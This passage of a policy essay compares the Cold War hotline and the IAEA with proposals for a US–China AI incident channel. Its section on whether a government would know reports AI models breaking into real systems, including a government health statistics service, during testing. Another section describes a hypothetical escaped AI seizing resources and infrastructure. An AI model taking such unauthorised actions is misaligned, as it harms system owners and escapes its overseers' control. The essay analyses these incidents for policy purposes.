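A broad privilege for incident reports could also leave an injured person with no way to prove a case, because an AI company usually holds nearly all the evidence of what its model did. Aviation and medicine both address this by protecting the analysis while leaving the underlying facts available. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's incident report out of court but let the other side obtain the transcripts and logs. That seems fair, although a company worried about what its logs would reveal would still have a reason not to report.

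Lawsuits are also one of the few pressures on AI developers while no regulator can order them to fix their systems. Airlines that report their mistakes still have to satisfy the FAA. If a legislature shielded AI companies from liability before giving a regulator comparable powers, it would weaken one incentive for safety without replacing it.

It is also uncertain how much liability explains companies' silence. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach without a promise of immunity, but not until five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It then let outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. The company may have feared lawsuits, or it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, which immunity laws cannot prevent.

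## The 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline and its use in later crises

The Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963, gave American and Soviet leaders a quick way to warn each other about dangerous mistakes. Two nuclear powers have no regulator above them, so each will give such a warning only if it thinks the warning serves its own interests.

### What went wrong in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while their leaders struggled to exchange letters. An official message typically took six hours to arrive. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement. By the time it had drafted a reply, a tougher letter had arrived, demanding that the US remove its missiles from Turkey, and President Kennedy and his advisers had to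 guess what Moscow wanted.

Officials had raised the idea of a direct line without success as early as 1958, according to Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). In April 1962 the United States put "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government into a draft disarmament treaty, and in July, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft. But both clauses were part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its clause from the rest.

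After the crisis, the United States proposed the link in a working paper on December 12, 1962, as one of several measures against accidental war that the two sides could adopt together or separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on April 5, 1963, which surprised officials in Washington. On June 20, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva, their first bilateral arms control agreement, which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward". The line opened on August 30.

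### A teleprinter, not a red telephone

Films and campaign advertisements show the hotline as a red telephone, but it has never been a telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provided for teleprinters, machines that type out text sent from far away. Text was safer because a listener might misunderstand speech. A message went through these steps:

1. The sender typed it in Russian or English, whichever was the sender's own language. Each country gave the other four sets of its machines so that both alphabets would print.
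2. A coding device scrambled the text using a key on a tape. Each country delivered its tapes through its embassy, and neither had to reveal its more secret coding methods.
3. The text travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, which was useful because a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident.
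4. The receiving side translated it and took it to the leader.

The American machines were in the Pentagon. When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned this, he had the line extended to the White House.

The two governments have upgraded the equipment three times. They agreed on satellite circuits in 1971, but the circuits did not begin operating until 1978. Fax machines, which could also send maps and charts, followed in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984). Since January 2008 the leaders have been able to send email over a dedicated computer network.

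### The Six-Day War

Until June 1967 the two governments used the line only for tests and New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. They did not use it even in the tense weeks before Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The researchers Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whom Miller cites, take this as a sign that Moscow was not interested in preventing the war.

On June 5, 1967, a few hours after the Six-Day War began, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first substantive message over the hotline, asking the United States to use its influence on Israel. He and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

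The early hotline messages of the 1967 Six-Day War were mostly reassuring. Johnson's first answer, in which he promised to do what he could to end the fighting, reached Moscow two minutes after it left Washington. On June 6 he suggested a ceasefire with a withdrawal of troops. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and meanwhile the Soviet delegate at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled in Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Americans would probably have agreed to a ceasefire with a withdrawal. The hotline could not speed up communication within the Soviet government.

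On June 8 Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American naval ship off Gaza. The United States sent planes to the scene, and the Soviets could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and the planes. Thompson said this made a big impression on the Russians. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1967) the next day that this use of the hotline was "the purpose for which it was invented".

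By the morning of June 10, Israel was advancing in Syria, a Soviet ally. Kosygin warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps, including "military" ones, and that a clash could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Some of those present worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down.

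Johnson sent a calm, reassuring reply over the hotline. He also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning to the Soviets. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow immediately.

Kosygin answered that the Israelis were advancing on Damascus. The Americans thought this was probably true but had no way to check, so Helms tried to reach friendly governments that still had diplomats there. Tension eased only after Israel accepted ceasefire arrangements. The White House learned of this from a televised UN Security Council meeting. By then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

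It is therefore hard to credit the hotline with ending the crisis, but it was fast. Kosygin sent his threat at 8:48 a.m., and Johnson had a translation by 9:05, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Johnson's reply left at 9:39, 51 minutes after the threat.

### The 1971 accidents agreement

The 1963 memorandum reserved the link for "time of emergency" without defining an emergency. On September 30, 1971, the two governments agreed on some cases in which they had to warn each other. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) committed each side to:

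- report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war, and try to disable the weapon if it was its own
- report immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

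The two sides would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages of this kind. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information.

These duties resemble mandatory incident reporting, but without a regulator. Except for planned launches, each government decides whether an event is dangerous enough to report. The agreement has no penalty for failing to report and no expiry date.

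### Pressure and protest in the 1970s

The next recorded use of the hotline, ten weeks later, concerned a war between India and Pakistan, not an accident. President Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to restrain India, its ally. On December 12, 1971, he sent a message warning that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, admitted in a memoir excerpted by Time that the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's communications, but he chose it because it conveyed urgency. Nixon also ordered an aircraft carrier group into the Bay of Bengal to reinforce the message.

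Moscow replied the next morning that it was looking into the matter. A day later it passed on India's assurance that it had no plans to attack West Pakistan's forces or take territory there, according to the Office of the Historian. Nixon's pressure may have helped produce this assurance, or India may never have had such plans.

During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet and American leaders used the hotline before and after the most dangerous night but apparently not during it. On October 23, Leonid Brezhnev used it to send the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), complaining that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. Nixon answered in 34 minutes. The next evening, Brezhnev sent the much more serious *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), in which he proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together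 and said that otherwise he might have to act alone. The archived copy of this message has no hotline marking, unlike the previous day's letter.

Nixon later wrote that words were not working and that he wanted "even the shock of a military alert". American forces went on alert overnight, and Nixon's written reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., more than seven hours after Brezhnev's message. Brezhnev's answer also came through his ambassador. Nixon did not use the hotline to explain his reaction until October 27, when he quoted Brezhnev's threat in a *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*.

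Kissinger thought that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, argues from newly declassified documents that the two sides simply managed the crisis badly. If so, Kissinger misread the Soviets, which is the kind of misunderstanding the hotline was supposed to prevent.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter used the hotline to demand that it withdraw. He later called this the toughest message of his presidency. UPI (1979) reported that Brezhnev's reply arrived early the next day. According to the CPSU Politburo's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979), the Soviet leadership had approved the text, in which Brezhnev rejected Carter's assessment outright. Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan. The two leaders understood each other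 well enough, and exchanging letters faster could do little about a deliberate invasion.

The public record of later uses is incomplete. One known use was in October 2016, when President Obama warned Russia over the hotline not to use hackers to disrupt the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

### Whether the hotline reduced the risk of war

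Supporters of hotlines make strong claims for the Moscow–Washington line. Ronan Mainprize, in The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, calls it "an essential brake on the erosion of relations". The State Department's history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, says it "has proved its worth", citing the messages about American naval movements in 1967, its use in 1973 and the later agreements to modernise it.

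The 1967 example is the strongest of these because Johnson quickly explained a military movement that the Soviets might have misread. The 1973 example is much weaker because the leaders seem to have bypassed the hotline when the danger was greatest. The upgrades show that both governments wanted to keep the line, but it costs so little that they could have kept it without believing it had ever prevented a war.

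Miller, who favours hotlines, points out that they carry threats as easily as reassurance. He thinks Kosygin's message of June 10 made the crisis worse. Nixon's message in 1971 and Carter's in 1979 were also meant to apply pressure. A threat can still be useful if it shows a rival where the danger lies. After Kosygin's warning, a senior American official left the meeting to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. The warning also led Johnson to move the fleet, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

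Speed also has a drawback. The Simons found that in 1967 leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because news of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. Leaders who write to each other directly may also leave out officials who know more than they do.

Some strategists wanted the hotline to do more than prevent war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who was among the first to propose it, argued that enemies would also need to communicate to limit or end a nuclear war. The line was poorly suited to this. In 1983 a Harvard group warned that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991.

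As with the IAEA's inspectors, nobody knows what would have happened without the hotline. Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war in 1962 with much worse communications, so their successors' avoiding it too is weak evidence that the hotline helped. The leaders also had ambassadors, and by 1971 the Soviet embassy's channel was faster. Miller's comparison with an insurance policy is more convincing than the claim that the hotline's value has been proven. The hotline probably prevented one plausible misunderstanding, over the Liberty. That justified the expense of some teleprinters and a leased cable, but it doesn't show that the hotline prevented a war.

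### The preconditions of a hotline

The hotline connected only two governments, which was enough because they controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, but it worked less well when other countries were doing the fighting. Johnson could vouch for his own planes but not for Israel's army, and Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its operations was "not borne out". Rusk told senators that the United States could not be sure Israel would take its advice, and that the Soviets could not command the Arabs.

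The people at each end of the hotline also had to control the weapons. Before the first exchange, the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine, with good reason, since a promise of restraint means little if the person making it cannot enforce it. When Johnson agreed to move the Sixth Fleet, McNamara gave the order by telephone. The 1971 agreement likewise depends on a government being able to find and disable its own stray weapon.

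Clear causation is a hard precondition to meet, because leaders may need to know within minutes who carried out an attack. American officials first thought that Egypt had probably attacked the Liberty, but they quickly learned that Israel had done it because Israel told them. If Israel had kept quiet, the Americans might have used the hotline to blame Egypt, a Soviet ally, for an attack it had not carried out.

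A hotline also works only if leaders have time to use it. On June 10 Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in just over three hours, while they were still deciding what to do. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, less time than Johnson needed to answer Kosygin's threat. After an accidental launch, the hotline could help only if the country responsible sent a warning almost immediately and the other country believed it.

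Finally, the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments. They disagreed about nearly everything else, but each had seen that it could stumble into a war it did not want. They had shared an interest in preventing this before October 1962, and both had proposed better communications, but neither had made them a priority. The crisis made the link urgent enough for them to agree on it as a separate measure. Without a comparable scare, the United States and China did not establish a hotline until 1998, although American officials had first suggested one in 1971.

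The urgency behind the hotline did not last. Schelling had expected many more preparations for a crisis to follow, and in 1984 he was disappointed by how few had. Moscow and Washington agreed only in 1987 to set up permanently staffed centres for exchanging warnings.

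## A US–China hotline for AI incidents

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. A few weeks later, Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for work on global catastrophic risks, proposed something concrete they could agree on in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). He argued that the two governments could copy the Cold War agreements of 1963 and 1971 without immediately addressing harder subjects, such as US export controls on advanced chips.

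### Two designs

From 1963 Ruhl takes the line itself, which could be new or could run over existing links. From 1971 he takes the idea of agreeing in advance which events to report. An "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" could also oblige each government to announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement covers missile launches. He describes two situations in which a line would help:

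- An American military drone malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington wants the Chinese military to know that nobody intended whatever the drone is doing.
- China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a powerful AI, which is now gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act.

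The drone case resembles the attack on the USS Liberty in 1967, when Johnson explained his planes' movements to Kosygin. In both, one government gives assurances about its own equipment, and the other only has to hold its fire. In the laboratory case, neither government owns the system, so a call achieves little unless one of them can stop the system. The Cold War record offers much less support for a hotline for cases like this.

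Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a more modest design after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes that civilian officials exchange technical notices without first sending them up the political chain. The State Department could lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. The department already hosts the American end of the nuclear warning centres agreed in 1987. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh avoid military hosts because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military contacts most.

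They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. They would also keep clear attacks by a state, intelligence exchanges and arguments about blame off the channel. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists.

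Notification would be voluntary for both governments. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like regulation. Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. These tiers draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Officials would also exchange messages between incidents to keep the channel working.

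A follow-up from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would make notification part of a standing dialogue in which officials also agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the two countries' 1998 agreement on military maritime consultations. They think such talks can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both benefit.

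### The record of the existing lines

The United States and China announced a presidential telephone link in April 1998 and agreed in February 2008 to add one between their defence establishments. They have since added video calls and a hotline on cybercrime. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis, by these lines or other means.

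| Crisis | Who tried to make contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: US bombs China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton | President Jiang Zemin refused the call for several days |
| 2001: US surveillance plane and Chinese fighter collide | US ambassador in Beijing | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer |
| 2016: Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | US forces, by radio | The Chinese crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
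| 2020: China fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley, by the defence line | He reassured his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary | Neither could reach his counterpart |
| 2023: US shoots down a Chinese balloon | US defence secretary, by the defence line | China's defence minister refused the call |

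Elmgren and Koh describe the calls of 1999 and 2001 simply as unanswered. On either account, the delay would have made a warning about a fast-moving incident useless. China left the defence line dormant in 2022 and 2023 without formally suspending it. Even when both sides want to talk, a call requires 48 hours' notice.

The success in 2020 began when US officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack. Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Freeman and McFarland partly credit contacts outside government, who had told American defence officials about China's fears.

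One success in six is a poor record, though the known cases may not be typical. As Ruhl points out, governments classify most crisis communications, and a refused call probably makes the news more often than a successful one.

### Why Beijing may not answer

According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Just as a driver who feels protected may drive faster, the United States may take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China if it expects that a call can defuse a crisis. Beijing also thinks that agreeing on rules for encounters with these ships and aircraft legitimises operations it wants stopped. Some Chinese experts write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call would lose those chances.

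A simpler explanation is that Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak for their government, and dealing directly with foreigners could expose them to accusations of foreign influence. Nobody replies until the leadership has decided what to say, which may take days.

China seems more willing to talk when it is afraid. It welcomed Milley's call when it thought an attack might be imminent, but refused to talk about the balloon. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar, told Mishra that Beijing typically favours private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation (*China: Nuclear Crisis Communications and Risk Reduction*, 2024).

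The seatbelt objection applies well to Ruhl's drone, which would be one more American weapon operating near China. It is weaker for a civilian model that escapes from a laboratory. A warning line to Beijing is unlikely to make American companies run more dangerous tests, though Beijing could argue that it would.

The slow chain of command would affect every kind of AI warning. A text channel might help. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's suggestion that it let officials acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm receipt without committing the government to anything.

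American space operators can already send warnings of imminent satellite collisions directly to their Chinese counterparts, without going through the foreign ministry or embassies, according to Mishra's interview with Zhao. This channel is closer to what Elmgren and Koh want than the 1963 hotline is, and it is probably a better precedent. But a collision warning need not accuse anyone, while telling China that an American AI has broken into a Chinese network means admitting a serious failure.

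### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

After Trump's visit in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The leaders had discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

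On September 20 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate that fell well short of a treaty. The US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China confirmed discussing AI but did not say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

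Five days later, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still called it AI in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

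In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary had listed neither subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that the governments had announced no separate date for the November exchange. They had not said publicly:

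- which incidents would qualify
- who would staff the channel
- what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for overall US–China relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

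Starting with a principle may be sensible. Zhao suggested in 2024 that Chinese leaders would more readily accept general principles, such as keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that these principles could then lead the bureaucracy to work on the details. The details of the incident channel are not yet public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

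### Whether a government would know

Johnson could explain what his planes were doing because his own armed forces flew them. Private companies own most frontier models and may not know what their models have done. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI noticed the intrusion and told the US government.

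Existing oversight leaves gaps in handling AI incidents. Before deployment, CAISI evaluates models under agreements with the main American laboratories, and China's Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments. But a model can cause an incident during internal testing, before either process is complete. California's reporting law can require a warning within 24 hours, but only when lives are in imminent danger. That warning goes to an authority such as a law enforcement or public safety agency.

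Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility could cause confusion. They would still set up the channel, because AI risks are growing quickly and mature reporting systems may take too long to develop. That is reasonable for incidents a government hears about, but it could not use the channel to share incidents it doesn't know about.

### Accident or attack

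A break-in by a malfunctioning AI agent may look to the victim much like one that a government ordered. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A hotline message might prevent this, but a government that had ordered an attack could also use the hotline to call it an accident.

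Governments can use a hotline with less evidence about an incident's causes than an accident investigator needs. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor Anthropic could fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, but they knew whose model it was, who was running the test and that nobody had approved the attack. A rival government would mainly want to know those things in a crisis.

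The receiving government would also need a reason to believe the sender. The sender could include details that helped the victim stop the intrusion, such as the accounts the agent had taken over, which a real attacker would be reluctant to give up. But the same details might reveal how the model gets into systems, or a software flaw the sender would rather keep secret, which could make either government hesitate to share them. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder progress.

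Elmgren and Koh exclude clear state attacks, but this does not avoid this problem. Officials can apply the exclusion only once they know who was responsible, and they would most need to talk before then.

### Whether there is time

If Ruhl is right that an AI emergency might leave only minutes to respond, a channel that depends on a decision from China's leadership will be too slow. The defence line, which requires 48 hours' notice, would be useless. Direct contact between technical staff might be fast enough, provided they had permission to act on a message before consulting anyone.

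Some 2026 incidents unfolded more slowly. OpenAI, for example, noticed something irregular about two months before the public heard of the Hugging Face breach. In a case like that, a notice that took 12 hours to arrive could still help a victim close off access. Future agents may well do their damage faster, but so far noticing an incident has often taken far longer than reporting it would have, and a faster hotline would not help anyone notice sooner.

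### Whether both governments fear the same thing

The Cuban missile crisis left the US and Soviet governments afraid of the same war. Elmgren and Koh see some signs that the US and China are developing a similar shared fear about AI. They think that Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model helped persuade the Trump administration to strengthen oversight of frontier models, and they report that Chinese experts were worried about Mythos too. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

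The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs at the same summit. In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence against them was to keep its technological lead. Officials who see the other country's models as the main danger will want to receive warnings but may be less willing to send them.

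China may have its own reasons for silence. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that it is harder for China to be open because, unlike the Soviet Union, it is not militarily balanced with the United States. The same could apply to AI if Beijing believes it is behind and does not want to show by how much.

However, a warning line needs much less shared interest than a treaty. In the model of an AI race described earlier, a shared fear of disaster does little to slow either side. A hotline only requires that both governments prefer to avoid a fight over an accident, not that they slow down. Their interests probably overlap most when criminals or terrorists steal or misuse a model, which benefits neither government, and least when a leading national laboratory has an embarrassing failure that reveals its capabilities.

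### Open-weight models and third countries

Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to the United States and China at first, because the two countries lead in frontier AI and adding others would bring delays and competing agendas. But a model's weights can spread beyond the country where it was developed if the developer publishes them or someone steals them. Neither government could then switch off every copy. The University of Toronto's experimental worm shows that such a model can power an attack without any company's servers.

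A call would still be worth making. Each government could deny responsibility and share what it knew about how the attack worked, which might stop them from blaming each other. The attack would continue until the owners of the affected machines dealt with it.

Third countries raise a problem that also arose in 1967, when neither Johnson nor Kosygin could command the armies doing the fighting. In Ruhl's laboratory case, the call would help most if Washington or Beijing had influence over the laboratory's government. Someone would also have to contact that government, because it would not be on the line. Australia, whose health statistics service OpenAI's model entered, would not be on the line either. Elmgren and Koh allow for more countries to join later.

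### The case for starting before a crisis

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still want the channel. Elmgren and Koh call it one of the cheapest tools available to either government. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Even Freeman and McFarland, who doubt that Beijing will answer in most crises, think waiting for a disaster to force cooperation is a gamble. They point out that the two countries held regular talks from the 1950s, long before diplomatic recognition, and that these talks are credited with reducing the risk of war at several points.

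The argument from cost is stronger than the argument from the Cold War, because it does not depend on the 1963 hotline having prevented anything. The claim that a hotline builds habits of communication has more mixed support. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential line since 1998, but their leaders have not developed the habit of answering each other in a crisis. Regular, low-profile contact between officials has a better record, which favours technical notices over another presidential hotline.

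The channel could also make silence look suspicious, because each side would come to expect warnings. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power grid and Washington sends no warning because the company has not noticed. Beijing might take the silence as evidence that the attack was deliberate. The two governments could reduce this danger by acknowledging from the start that each will miss some of its own companies' incidents, and by using the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. The 1971 agreement already lets either side ask about an unexplained nuclear incident.

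## The origins of the IAEA and the counting of fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what governments report about their nuclear material, whereas a government that receives a warning over a hotline has to decide whether to believe it. The agency's system of accounts and inspections is known as safeguards. Governments took half a century to give the agency its present powers, and their first attempt at international control failed completely.

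### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, a few months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US State Department asked a panel of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. The panel, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection and similar policing, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. It proposed an international authority that would own and run the facilities needed to make a bomb. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to determine what its owners intended.

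Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added a provision that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and establishing controls afterwards. The United States insisted on keeping its bombs until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. At the end of December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

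Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans attacked the Soviet position for lacking one. But Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

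The American and Soviet governments both understood Hiroshima as a clear warning, but each concluded that it needed the bomb, so they lacked the shared interest that an agreement on international control required. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI has had no Hiroshima, but the failure of the 1946 negotiations suggests that even a comparable disaster might not be enough to produce an agreement.

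### An agency to promote nuclear power

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by then, ending the American monopoly. The new agency would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they did not use that help for military purposes. Eighty-one nations approved its statute in October 1956, and it began work in 1957.

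The IAEA's safeguards were weak at first. They applied to individual plants or supplies of fuel, so a country could have one reactor under safeguards and another outside them. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear body of six Western European countries, inspect itself. The IAEA's first director general, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower by telegram, and the American representative on its board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Washington cared more about binding West Germany into a stable Western Europe. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there for more than 20 years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the deal kept the agency's safeguards out of most of Western Europe until 1978, and that the Soviet bloc also kept the agency's inspectors out.

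The superpowers changed their minds because the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both in 1962, and because bomb tests by France in 1960 and China in 1964 suggested that many more countries might follow. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that a country that breaks its safeguards agreement therefore also breaks the treaty.

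The treaty does not place the same duty on the five countries that already had the bomb. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States let the agency inspect only facilities they have volunteered, and they can withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspections only of particular facilities and materials. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but it inspects the countries with the most weapons less thoroughly than most others.

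The treaty also has a gap for submarines. It bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear engines, so a country can take material out of safeguards to fuel a warship. Canada, a strong supporter of the treaty, announced plans for a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 and dropped them two years later.

### Whether a crisis created the agency

The IAEA is only partly a post-crisis reform. No accident or attack prompted its founding, which came 12 years after Hiroshima and owed as much to hopes for cheap power as to fear. Its later growth fits that description better. Fischer observed that the advanced countries kept the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was going well and gave it a larger role when things went badly. They expanded its role after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and again after 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

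Iraq had exposed a basic weakness in comprehensive safeguards. In practice, inspectors checked whether a country's declarations were correct but had few means of finding out whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency started a programme to fix this. It could make some changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that adopts the protocol gives the agency more information and lets inspectors into more places. But each country has to agree to it, and it came six years after the discovery in Iraq that prompted it.

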